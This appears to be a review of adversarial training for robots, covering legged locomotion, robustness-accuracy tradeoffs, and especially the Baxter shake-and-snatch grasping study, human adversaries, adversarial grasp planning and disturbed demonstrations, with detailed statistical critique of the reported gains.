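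CoDRA showed no such advantage on the single pole. Its undisturbed cost was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL, though the runs varied so much that these differences were not significant. Lee and Lee point out that a fall ended the attempt on the double pole but not on the single one. They suggest that restraining the adversary matters most when it could otherwise cause a failure the protagonist can't recover from.

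Wu and colleagues use a training method that discourages attacks on a robot already close to falling, and they report gains over earlier adversarial methods. Their policies scored 300 on a walking task and 310 on a running task against newly trained adversaries, compared with 258 and 268 for RARL. These gains are uncertain because there were only five training runs, with standard deviations of roughly 30 to 50. On a hopping task, the average was 190 and the standard deviation was 191. Their policies also scored higher on average when the researchers changed the robots' physical properties. The study has no domain-randomization baseline, so it can't show whether an adversary was needed for these gains.

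Other recent studies of legged robots also report benefits from adversarial training. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under steady pushes stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds with adversarial training and 8.48 seconds without it, in tests that lasted at most 10 seconds.

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, as well as in simulation. Their adversary alters both sensor readings and motor commands, and is penalized each time it intervenes. They argue that constant attacks are easy for a policy to detect and make it overcautious, while a few well-timed ones reveal its real weaknesses. They report that this training helped the robot cross difficult terrain and follow fast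 whole-body movements more reliably.

### The cost to ordinary performance

The clearest evidence of harm from adversarial training comes from adversaries that alter what a robot senses. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a wheeled robot that follows a person. One neural network used camera images to recognize the gestures that switched the robot on or off. Another turned laser distance measurements into driving commands. Neither experiment involved an adversary that pushed the robot.

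For the camera network, adversarial training meant changing each image slightly to make the network's error as large as possible, then training the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\mu\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\mu)\big)$$

In this formula, x is an image, y is the correct gesture, f is the network with parameters θ, and L measures its error. The change μ may alter each colour value by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 255. A change of 2 is invisible to people.

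The researchers tested the networks on the physical robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask. The ordinary network and the one trained with ε = 1 each misclassified 2 gestures in ways that wrongly switched the robot on or off. The network trained with ε = 2 made 18 such errors.

The laser network had to learn never to drive forward when something was less than 20 cm ahead. The team imposed this rule at three levels of strictness, using a training method that could guarantee it. The ordinary network completed all seven driving scenarios, while the three safer ones completed five, four and none. But the ordinary network was more dangerous under attack, because a manipulated laser scan could make it drive towards a large object 10 cm away.

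Seven scenarios are a small test, but the pattern is plausible. The strictest network gave the right answer for only 57% of its training examples, so it had barely learned to follow anyone. Lechner and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions about the training, that the average error outside the protected situations must be at least as large as the error inside them. The two less strict networks failed only while driving forward, close to the situations where the rule forbids it.

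Better training methods reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training but did not eliminate the loss. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models, including larger networks and newer designs. In one experiment, networks steered a simulated car from camera images. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 test runs in summer and winter, the seasons in the training data. No network trained against strong image changes could drive safely, even in those seasons.

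Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which none of the networks had seen in training. It taught the networks to ignore tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image, but this did not help them cope with a natural change of season.

The results for gestures were less one-sided. With a standard network, ResNet50, moderate adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 77% but cut accuracy on ordinary images from 93.5% to 68.6%. The largest network in the study, trained with a more advanced method, reached 89.7% under attack and 88.9% on ordinary images. The latter figure was slightly better than the same network achieved without adversarial training (85.9%) but below the best network trained without it (94.1%).

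Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. How much that loss matters depends on how often somebody manipulates the robot's images. A robot that nobody attacks is less accurate across all its images and gets little in return.

### From walking to grasping

A robot can overfit to one adversary or train against an adversary that is too strong. Both problems come from adversarial training itself, so they could arise just as easily with a gripper. Testing the robot against an adversary from another training run would reveal overfitting.

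Luck is much harder to control for on a physical gripper. The RARL team trained 50 policies for each task in simulation. If each policy needed the 700 hours that Pinto and Gupta's robot spent practising, training that many would take one robot about four years of continuous work. A physical study can usually compare a handful of policies at most, even though the locomotion results show how much policies can differ between training runs.

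The size of the gains in walking does not carry over to grasping, because the two tasks require different skills. A walking robot senses a push and can take another step to recover, but in a simple planar grasp, the policy can do nothing more once the jaws have closed. An adversary can therefore teach such a policy where to hold an object, but not how to react. The walking results are more relevant to grippers that adjust their grip while holding the object.

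The losses that Lechner's teams measured are also a poor guide to adversarial grasping. Their image changes did not alter the correct answer, so the network had to learn to ignore them. An adversary that reshapes an object changes where the good grasps are, and the policy has to adjust to the change. An adversary that pulls on a held object does not affect the camera image taken before the grasp, only whether the attempt counts as a success.

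## A robot arm that shakes or snatches the object

Pinto and colleagues tested an adversary on a physical robot before they developed RARL for simulated walkers. Their Baxter robot practised grasping while an adversary tried to shake the object out of its hand or snatch it with the other arm. They presented the 2016 study, *Supervision via Competition*, at the ICRA robotics conference in May 2017.

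After this training, the robot lifted unfamiliar objects in 82% of attempts, compared with 68% for a policy trained without an adversary. Nobody shook or pulled the objects in these tests, and the minimax theory gives no reason to expect an improvement under those conditions.

### Fifteen shakes and thirty-six snatches

The protagonist makes planar grasps in the same way as the lab's 2015 robot. Its network rates 18 gripper angles for each of 128 patches of the camera image, giving 2,304 candidate grasps. During training, the robot picks among them at random, favouring those with high ratings, so it also tries some with low ratings.

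Once the robot has lifted an object, the adversary makes a single move. The shaking adversary uses the arm that holds the object. It turns the hand to one of five orientations and shakes it in one of three directions, for a total of 15 options. The snatching adversary uses Baxter's other arm, which pushes its fingers around the object, closes them and pulls. It has 36 options, from nine places to grab and four angles, and it can't control the arm that holds the object.

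The adversary learns only which option to choose, because the strength of a shake never changes. Every shake moves the hand back and forth twice a second with an amplitude of 25 mm. If the motion is roughly sinusoidal, its peak acceleration is

$$(2\pi \times 2)^2 \times 0.025 \approx 3.9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

or about 40% of gravity. A 500 g object weighs about 5 newtons, and the shake adds at most 2 more. Baxter's gripper can squeeze with 35 newtons, enough to resist 42 newtons of sliding force if the coefficient of friction is 0.6. A shake would rarely defeat such a grip.

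Pinto and colleagues therefore cut the grip to 7 newtons while collecting the adversarial data, to favour the adversary. With the same friction, the grip then resists only 8.4 newtons of force. At that level, the robot can lose the object because its surface is slippery or because an off-centre hold lets it twist.

The adversary's network has the same design as the protagonist's, but with 15 or 36 outputs instead of 18. Its input is the image patch around the grasp point, rotated so that the fingers always close along the same line. This lets the adversary choose a move to suit the grasp. But the image is taken before the grasp, so it doesn't show whether the object has since tilted or slid between the fingers.

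### A lower label for a loose grasp

Pinto and colleagues write the protagonist's goal as

$$\min_{W^p}\Big(L^p(u^p)-\alpha\,\min_{W^a}L^a(u^a)\Big)$$

where W^p and W^a are the parameters of the two networks, and u^p and u^a are the grasp and the adversary's move. The loss L^p is 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it fails. The adversary's loss L^a is 0 if it dislodges the object and 1 if it does not. The weight α sets how much the contest counts. The adversary can't change L^p, so whatever it gains, the protagonist loses through the second term. Each game consists of one grasp and one reply, whereas a RARL adversary acts at every step of a long attempt.

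The objective reaches the protagonist through its training labels. In ordinary self-supervised learning, every lift gets the label 1, however precarious it was. Here the label for a grasp is

$$y=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the grasp failed}\\[2pt] 1-\alpha\,\max_{u}\Phi_A(s_+,u) & \text{if the robot lifted the object}\end{cases}$$

Φ_A is the adversary network's estimate of its chance of dislodging the object with move u, given the image s₊ of the grasped object. The maximum selects the move with the highest estimate. If that estimate is 60% and α is 0.5, the lift gets a label of 0.7.

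The formula uses the predicted chance rather than the outcome of the actual shake. A loose grasp that happens to survive still gets a low label if similar grasps have failed before. This makes the labels less noisy, but they are only as accurate as the adversary's predictions.

Suppose grasp A lifts an object in 95% of attempts, and the best shake then dislodges it 70% of the time. Grasp B lifts it in 85% of attempts, and the best shake then dislodges it 25% of the time. If the adversary's predictions are accurate, the average labels with weight α are 0.95(1 − 0.70α) for A and 0.85(1 − 0.25α) for B.

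| α | Average label for A | Average label for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The two averages are equal when 0.10 = 0.4525α, or at α of about 0.22. A robot trained with a higher α chooses B, the firmer grasp, and its undisturbed success falls from 95% to 85%. Pinto and colleagues do not state the α they used, so readers cannot calculate how strongly their labels favoured firmness over an easy lift.

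In this example, the adversary makes undisturbed grasping less successful. On the real robot, undisturbed grasping became more successful, so the new labels must also have some other effect. Perhaps the grasps that withstand shaking are usually also the ones that lift most reliably, or perhaps the labels help the network learn more from each attempt.

### The training rounds

The shaking stage went as follows:

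1. Train the protagonist on about 40,000 random grasps from the 2015 experiment, labelled 0 or 1.
2. Grasp objects with this network and apply a random shake to whatever the robot lifts. Train the adversary on the results, then retrain the protagonist with the reduced labels.
3. Grasp again, but now let the adversary choose the shake it rates most likely to succeed. Retrain the adversary on the accumulated data, then the protagonist.
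4. Repeat step 3.

The snatching stage started with the protagonist that had been trained against shaking and added two more rounds. The numbers below are rounded, as in the paper.

| | Shaking | Snatching |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 2 |
| Grasp attempts | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Objects lifted | 2,400 | 700 |
| Objects dislodged | 500 | 200 |

The robot lifted something in only 27% of attempts during the shaking stage, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to the exploratory way it chose its grasps. Even against a weak grip, the adversary succeeded with only 21% of its shakes and 29% of its snatches.

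The researchers trained a baseline network on 56,000 attempts with no adversary. The adversarially trained network learned from about 51,000 attempts in total. The baseline got more attempts because two robots that both practise grasping collect data faster than one robot and an opponent. This reasoning fits snatching better than shaking, which needs only one arm.

### Results for each object

The robot tried to grasp ten objects it had never encountered, ten times each. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the object 30 cm off the table. In the first test, the gripper squeezed with 7 newtons and had no rubber on its fingers, and the robot chose from 128 image patches. The table lists the successes out of ten for each object, with the training rounds in order and the objects that gained most at the top.

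| Object | No adversary | Shaking 1 | Shaking 2 | Shaking 3 | Snatching 1 | Snatching 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water gun 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
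| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Overall** | **47%** | **43%** | **52%** | **58%** | **55%** | **65%** |

The 43% in the second column is probably the result for the network trained after the random shakes. Pinto and colleagues attribute the next figure, 52%, to 6,000 adversarial examples from two rounds.

In the second test, the researchers raised the grip strength to its maximum, put rubber on the fingers and sampled ten times as many patches. They tested only the baseline and the final network from each stage. The earliest gains were again the largest.

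| Object | No adversary | After shaking | After snatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water gun 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Tennis pack | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Water gun 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Turtle toy | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Slingy box | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Foam bottle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Soap bottle | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Overall** | **68%** | **80%** | **82%** |

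Changing the equipment and sampling raised the baseline by 21 points, more than the adversary added in either test. The ring toy shows why, because no policy ever lifted it with a weak grip and every policy lifted it every time with a strong one. Better training could therefore make no difference in either condition.

Much of the adversary's benefit comes from two water guns, which account for 9 of the 18 extra successes in the first test and 8 of the net 14 in the second. Without them, the second result would be 75% for the baseline and 82.5% with the adversary. Successes on the hand tool fell from ten to six when the adversary was used. The baseline also did worse on the tennis pack with the better equipment than without it, which suggests that a score out of ten can easily change by several successes for reasons unrelated to the adversary.

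Pinto and colleagues describe the trained protagonist as more robust, but neither test measured robustness, because they never shook or snatched the objects that the finished policies had lifted. The training data don't measure it either, because the paper gives the number of dislodged objects only for each stage as a whole, not for each round. It is therefore unknown whether the final policy held objects any better than the first against the adversary it had trained with, or against a different one.

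*EquiDexFlow* (2026), a method for generating grasps with multi-fingered hands, runs such a test in simulation. It uses a simple existing protocol that pushes the held object in six directions in turn, and a grasp passes if the object moves less than 2 cm each time. The push is only about a twentieth of the object's weight, but it is the same for every policy and no adversary chooses it.

### What ten objects can establish

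Each overall percentage comes from 100 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between 68% and 82% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), which would be fairly convincing. But ten attempts on one water gun mostly show how well the robot handles that water gun, so to predict success on other objects, it is better to count objects than attempts.

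A paired t-test does this by checking whether the differences for the ten objects are consistently above zero. In the strong-grip test they are +5, +4, +4, +3, +2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −4. They average 1.4 successes in ten, with a standard error of 0.86, so p is about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 33.

The weak-grip result has stronger statistical support. The same test, comparing 47% with 65%, gives a p-value of about 0.02 and an interval from 4 to 32 points for the difference. After the shaking stage alone, the comparison is 47% with 58%, and the p-value is about 0.07.

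However, the weak-grip test favoured the adversarially trained policy, which had made 11,000 attempts with the same 7-newton grip. Most of the baseline's data came from the 2015 robot, which gripped hard and had rubber on its fingers. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore come from practice with a weak grip. The strong-grip test is closer to the conditions in which the baseline learned, and the evidence for adversarial training is weaker there.

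Pinto and colleagues also argue that adversarial data is more valuable than ordinary data, because 6,000 adversarial examples led to 52% success, while an extra 16,000 ordinary examples led to only 47%. The p-value is about 0.2, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

How large would a convincing experiment have to be? For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of independent trials in each condition is

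$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 290 trials per condition. The survey *Physical AI* gives a similar figure, 356, for distinguishing 60% from 70%, and warns that trials on a shared setup may be correlated, which increases the number needed.

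Detecting a 14-point gain would take about 30 objects, if others vary as much as these ten did. More attempts on the same ten would not solve the problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, recommends at least 20 unseen objects for a rough screening and 93 for a claim accurate to 10 points. Testing on only ten was not unusual, and it still isn't. Of the 40 surveyed papers that report how many unseen objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

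Pinto and colleagues also report only one network for each condition, so their results can't distinguish a better method from a lucky training run. Much larger studies have this weakness too. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 50 real-world attempts for every task, policy and condition, but its confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs because measuring it would take too many resources.

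### Better labels

Pinto and colleagues attribute the gain, if it is real, to the adversary correcting the weak labels from the gripper's force sensor. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), which replaced the robot adversary with a person, also credits supervision that rejects unstable grasps.

A stricter label can help even if the robot only has to lift things. Suppose one grasp lifts an object 90% of the time, another lifts it 60% of the time, and the robot tries each once. Both attempts succeed, and so get the label 1, in 54% of cases. The labels rank the two grasps correctly only when the better one succeeds and the worse one fails, which happens 36% of the time.

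Suppose a shake then dislodges the object from the better grasp 20% of the time and from the worse one 70% of the time. If a lift that survives the shake counts for more than one that does not, the labels rank the grasps correctly 66% of the time, so the same two attempts teach the robot more about ordinary lifting. This works only if the grasp that shakes loose more easily also fails more often in a plain lift. In the earlier example with grasps A and B, the opposite was true, and the stricter label did harm.

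The results weakly suggest that the assumption holds for some objects. In their 2015 experiment, Pinto and Gupta noticed a toy gun that slipped out of the fingers after the robot had recorded a successful grasp. A year later, water guns were among the objects that gained most from adversarial training. This may be because a long, uneven object is easy to pinch at a point where it will twist free, and shaking it reveals the weak grasp. Both toys fit this explanation, but two examples are not enough to confirm it.

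If the goal is stricter labels, a fixed test can replace a learned adversary. *ACRONYM* (Eppner, Mousavian and Fox, 2020) labelled 17.7 million simulated grasps with one routine, in which the hand closed on the object, moved up and down, and then rotated. A grasp counted as successful if both fingers still touched the object afterwards, and 59% passed. *GraspIT* (Koch, Karakurt and Sers, 2026) scored each grasp with a simulated slip test instead of labelling it only as a pass or fail. Of about 2.3 million candidates that had force closure, 17% failed the test.

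However, a shake does not always provide much new information. Eppner and colleagues compared their shaking routine, run without gravity, with a test under gravity. Only 7% of the grasps that held against gravity failed the shake. Pinto and colleagues' shakes dislodged 21% of the objects their robot had lifted. That robot's weak grip may explain part of the difference, since Eppner's simulated objects were light and had a high coefficient of friction of 1.

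The weak grip may have improved the labels even without the adversary. A robot that squeezes with 7 newtons drops many objects it would hold at 35, so lifting an object becomes a harder test of the grasp. A baseline trained with the same weak grip but no shaking would have shown how much the shaking added.

### Fresh data from the current policy

The adversarial rounds also changed the source of the training data, because the latest protagonist chose the grasps in each round. The robot therefore kept trying grasps that its network rated highly and finding out which failed. Such mistakes are especially useful for training, and a robot can collect them without an adversary.

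Pinto and Gupta found in 2015 that adding random grasps brought only small improvements once the robot had made about 20,000. Their network predicted the outcome of test grasps with 76.9% accuracy after training on random grasps, and with 79.3% after one round of data that the robot gathered using the network. 2,000 grasps gathered this way helped more than 20,000 random ones did.

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) saw a larger effect in actual grasping. After learning from 580,000 recorded attempts, their seven robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. The rate rose to 96% with another 28,000 attempts, gathered by the policy as it trained. The added data was less varied than the original data, but the researchers suggest that it worked as "hard negative mining", letting the policy quickly correct its overoptimistic estimates. This 9-point gain without any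 opponent is not far from the 14-point gain in the 2016 study.

It is unclear whether fresh data explains the 2016 result, because Pinto and colleagues do not say how the robot chose the baseline's 16,000 extra attempts. If it chose them at random, the baseline lacked the most useful kind of data, and its larger total helped little.

One result is weak evidence against this explanation. By the end of the first shaking round, the protagonist had learned from about 3,000 fresh grasps but scored 43%, 4 points below the baseline. In 2015, nearly all of the improvement had come from the first round of fresh data. The 4-point difference is well within chance, and the researchers did not test the network just before the first shaking round.

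### The adversary's skill

The scores from round to round offer some support for the idea that a skilled adversary matters. The protagonist scored 43% in the first shaking round, when the shakes were random, then 52% and 58% as the adversary learned. Its score also rose in the snatching stage, from 55% after the first round to 65% after the second.

This rise is consistent with a benefit from the adversary's skill, but each round also added new grasps, and fresh data would produce the same rise. The two stages are also not independent tests, because the protagonist began the snatching stage with everything it had learned from shaking, and Pinto and colleagues did not train a policy on snatching alone. The increase from 58% to 65% could come from two more rounds of any kind of practice. With the strong grip, snatching added only 2 points, both from the turtle toy.

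The adversaries may also not have become very skilled. The shaking network learned from about 2,400 shakes, an average of 160 for each of its 15 options. The snatching network had an average of about 19 examples per option, of which 5 or 6 succeeded. Both networks started with image features learned from a large photo collection, but they still had to learn from few examples which move would defeat which grasp. The paper does not compare the learned choices with random ones, which may have been almost as good.

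Random disturbances can produce a firmer hold. *Into My Arms* (2026) trained a simulated robot to carry large balls and people, with a 10% chance at each time step of a random push of 300 to 500 newtons. The robot learned a tighter hold than it did without the pushes, although its reward had no term for tightness. The experiment did not test whether pushes chosen by an adversary would have worked better.

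Newer systems can give an adversary far more information about its opponent. In the method of Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, a language model writes the robot's policy as a computer program, and a second model reads the program to look for weaknesses. If the program locates objects only at the start of a run, for instance, the adversary can move one halfway through. The adversary scores only when the policy first fails in a new scene and later improves there:

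$$U=(1-s_0)\,\max(0,\ s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

Here s₀ is the policy's success rate in the scene before it trains there, and s_end is its success rate two rounds later. An impossible scene yields no reward, whereas the 2016 adversary received as much reward for dislodging an object that no grasp could have held as for exposing a bad grasp.

Yoo and colleagues report that their adversary raised success by 14 to 20 percent in simulated scenes with changes not used in training. That is a better test of robustness than any in the 2016 study. But they compared their results only with those of the same systems refined on their original scenes, so the gain may come partly or wholly from the extra variety rather than the adversary's skill.

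In the 2016 study, a control policy trained against random shakes in all three rounds would have isolated the effect of the adversary's choice of shake. It would have had the same weak grip, amount of fresh data and kind of label as the adversarially trained policy. At the 2015 robot's pace, the control's 9,000 attempts would have taken roughly 126 hours, plus the time for the shaking.

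## Human and computed adversaries that try to free the object

The snatching arm of 2016 had about 700 attempts to learn where to pull. A person already knows much of this, and can see at a glance that a stick gripped in the middle may slide out lengthwise. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues, including Pinto, tested whether this knowledge makes people better adversaries.

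### Twenty-five people and a simulated robot

The team recruited 25 people, who used a keyboard to pull objects from the gripper of a simulated Baxter. Five people trained the robot on each of five objects: a bottle, a T-shape, a half-nut, a round nut and a stick. The robot made planar grasps and started with the network from Pinto and Gupta's 2015 experiment.

Whenever the robot lifted the object, the person chose one of six directions to pull it: up, down, left, right, inwards or outwards. The grasp got the label 0 if the lift failed, 1 if the object stayed in the gripper despite the pull, and 1 − α if the pull freed it. These labels used the actual result of the pull, whereas the 2016 labels relied on the adversary's predicted chance of success.

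The researchers set the strength of the pull for each object and kept it fixed during training, so that it would free the object from an unstable grasp but not from a stable one. This kept the adversary from becoming unbeatable.

Each person practised ten pulls and then played against the robot for 45 grasps, in five batches of nine, which took about ten minutes. The object always lay in the same orientation. The researchers told the participants to make the robot fail but did not tell them that it was learning from them.

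For comparison, the team trained some policies against a simulated adversary that learned from experience which pulls worked, and others with no adversary. Each finished policy made 50 test grasps, and a script pulled each lifted object in a random direction. In the table, the first number is the percentage of attempts in which the robot lifted the object, and the second is the percentage in which it still held the object after the pull. The human column gives the average over five people.

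| Object | Human adversary | Learned adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 67 / 40 | 60 / 38 | 14 / 4 |
| T-shape | 64 / 47 | 76 / 54 | 52 / 34 |
| Half-nut | 40 / 36 | 42 / 38 | 40 / 36 |
| Round nut | 72 / 46 | 54 / 50 | 80 / 40 |
| Stick | 93 / 67 | 64 / 54 | 50 / 18 |
| **Average** | **67 / 47** | **59 / 47** | **47 / 26** |

Training against a person raised both averages by about 20 points compared with no adversary. About half of the gain under pulls came from lifting more objects. The rest came from firmer grasps. The robot kept hold of 70% of the objects it lifted, compared with 56% without an adversary.

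The second number measures same-adversary robustness, because the test pulls came from the same six directions as the training pulls. The test pulls were also easier to withstand than a hostile person's, since the script chose them at random. The study did not test twists, shakes or knocks, so it provides no evidence of held-out robustness.

### Large gains for two objects

The bottle and the stick account for nearly all of the improvement in undisturbed success. On the other three objects, undisturbed success averaged 59% with a human adversary and 57% without one.

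Duan and colleagues explain that the robot could pick up the bottle and the stick without a firm grip. The participants' pulls exposed these weak grasps, but the policy trained without an adversary was slow to find better ones. The two nuts have curved parts that the gripper can hold firmly, and that policy found these by luck. The researchers conclude that an adversary helps most with objects that offer few firm grasps.

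This explains the results under pulls better than the results without them. If a weak grip were enough to pick up a bottle, the policy trained without an adversary would probably have lifted it in more than 14% of attempts. Its grasps may have been so marginal that they lifted the bottle only occasionally. Rejecting them would then improve ordinary lifting too, as the argument about stricter labels predicts.

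On the half-nut, the policies trained by all five people scored the same as the policy with no adversary. They probably all learned nearly the same grasps. A random pull freed the half-nut only about 10% of the time, so the adversary had few weak grasps to expose. The robot's main problem was failing to lift the object in 60% of attempts, which pulls after a lift can't directly correct.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Duan and colleagues report that policies trained against people did significantly better than those trained without an adversary (p ≤ 0.001), but they advise caution because the effect varied widely between objects. They had only one policy per object in each of the two comparison conditions. If the five objects are the units of comparison, as in the analysis of the 2016 study, a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.17 without pulls and p ≈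 0.09 with them.

### Why people were not clearly better adversaries

The researchers expected people to train the robot better than the learned adversary, but they found no significant difference. Policies trained against either kind of adversary still held the object after 47% of attempts on average, and the learned adversary did better on the T-shape.

One reason is that knowledge of the object didn't always help. Almost any pull would free the bottle from a bad grasp, so an adversary with no understanding of bottles did nearly as well as a person. People had their largest advantage with the stick. Several grasps of it failed only when it was pulled along its length. Some participants found effective pulls from the start, while the learned adversary tried many that had no effect.

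Another reason is that people did not always try to win. One participant said that some pulls seemed hard for the robot, so "after some time I didn't apply that perturbation again". Others were more persistent. One pulled the stick outwards until the robot could withstand it, then pulled it to the right until the robot could withstand that too.

The researchers also trained one policy on all five objects, presented at random in varied positions and orientations. One of them acted as the adversary for 200 training grasps. In 200 test grasps, the robot lifted the object 52% of the time and still held it after a random pull 34% of the time. After training with the learned adversary, the figures were 28% and 22%. This suggests that an expert's pulls can improve training more than a learned adversary's when the task is harder, but the result comes from a single training run with a person who knew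 the purpose of the experiment. The team reports no result for training without an adversary on this task.

Neither experiment included a policy trained against random pulls. In the main study, the learned adversary could make at most 45 pulls, fewer than eight per direction, so its choices may have been little better than random. If so, its results suggest that the benefit came more from pulling on the object than from choosing the direction well.

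### An adversary inside a grasp planner

An adversary can also be part of a calculation done before the robot moves. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of a grasp as a game in which one player chooses the pose of a multi-fingered hand and the other moves the object to escape the grasp.

The method plans each grasp from scratch instead of training a policy. It uses the object's shape and position to calculate where the hand and fingers should go, which takes about 0.3 to 1 second depending on the hand. Because it involves no training, the planner cannot overfit to a training adversary, but its model of how objects escape can still be wrong.

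The planner looks for a grasp in which the object cannot move at all without running into the hand. Let x be the pose of the hand, δ a small movement of the object, and φ(x, δ) a function that is negative when the hand and the moved object overlap. A firm grasp satisfies

$$\phi(x,0)\ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(x,\delta)<0 \ \text{ for every small } \delta\ne 0$$

The first condition says that the hand does not cut into the object where it lies. The second says that every small shift or rotation would cause a collision. There are infinitely many possible movements, so the planner cannot check them all. The adversary instead looks for the movement that the current grasp fails to block:

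1. Line up the palm with the object and start with no movement.
2. Hold the object's latest movement fixed. Find a hand pose that brings the fingertips to the object's surface and blocks this movement, without the fingers colliding with each other or cutting into the object.
3. Hold the hand fixed. Find the largest movement, within a small limit, that the object can make without a collision.
4. Return to step 2. Stop when the object can hardly move, when the size of its movement stops changing, or after ten rounds.

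The hand player tries to bring the fingertips closer to the object, while the other player tries to move the object as far as possible. The game isn't zero-sum, because the players conflict only over whether the hand blocks the object's movement.

The search can also cycle, as alternating training can. In one failure, a rectangular object escaped to the left and then to the right, and the hand never blocked both sides. Yoo and colleagues, whose adversary looks for weaknesses in a robot's program, guard against this kind of relapse by accepting a revised program only if it does better in the adversary's new scene and no worse in any earlier one.

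### Results of the grasp-planning game

Chen and colleagues tested their planner on 58 objects with three simulated hands, making 100 attempts per object. Each grasp had to withstand the same six gentle pushes as in the *EquiDexFlow* tests. This test goes beyond the planner's own definition of a firm grasp, because the planner's adversary did not choose the pushes and the simulated objects responded to physical forces, which the planner ignores.

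The planner succeeded in 75.78% of attempts, with almost the same rate on all three hands. D(R,O), a learned method trained on 48 of the 58 objects, averaged 68.27%. It did slightly better than the planner on the three-fingered Barrett hand (78.93% against 76.59%) but much worse on the five-fingered ShadowHand (55.41% against 75.02%).

The researchers measured what the game added by removing the escaping player. Average success fell by 27.40 percentage points according to the abstract, or 25.56 according to the results section. The drop was 40.74 points on the four-fingered Allegro hand and 34.28 on the ShadowHand. These averages imply a drop of only about 2 to 7 points on the Barrett hand. The full planner also kept its advantage on the ShadowHand when the pushes were up to 15 times as strong.

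However, removing the escaping player left a very weak planner. It put the fingertips on the object and avoided collisions, but did not favor firm grasps over precarious ones. The comparison shows that a planner should consider how an object might escape, but it doesn't show that finding the escape requires an adversary. A planner that blocked a fixed or random set of movements would have been a better control.

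On physical robots, the planned grasps succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with a LeapHand (87.5%) and 34 of 40 with a ShadowHand (85.0%). The hand had to hold each of four objects (two cans, a drill and a mustard bottle) for three seconds. The researchers didn't pull or push the objects, so the trials measure only undisturbed success. They also didn't test another method on the same task, so the results can't show whether the game improved the success rate.

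The planner's main limitation is that it ignores friction. As a result, it may reject grasps that would hold in practice, and it performs poorly on large boxes, hammers and cylindrical cans, which a hand often can't enclose. The method also doesn't suit two-finger grippers, which rely on friction to hold an object.

### Disturbing a human demonstration

Many robots now learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded movements. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

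In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person demonstrates a task while a second person disturbs it. The second person moves objects around the table and shifts or turns the target when the gripper comes within 15 cm. They may also move the container or change the instruction partway through, for example by naming a different plate after the robot has picked up the fruit. The first person has to adapt and finish the task.

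The second person disturbs a human operator, and the policy learns by copying the operator's corrections. Unlike in the other experiments, the policy doesn't take part in the contest, so the adversary cannot respond to the policy's weaknesses. The policy also never receives a lower label for a loose grasp.

The main experiment used an AgiBot G1 robot and π₀, a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The task was to pick up a named fruit and put it on a plate of a given colour. The researchers recorded 80 demonstrations with disturbances (96,000 video frames) and 120 ordinary ones (90,000 frames). Recording and labelling each set took a little over an hour, but the disturbed demonstrations needed two people.

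The table gives the average success rates for the picking and placing steps, with ten attempts for each step under each condition.

| Test | Ordinary demonstrations | Disturbed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, standard table height | 47% | 100% |
| Undisturbed, second table height | 30% | 100% |
| Undisturbed, extreme table height | 13% | 72% |
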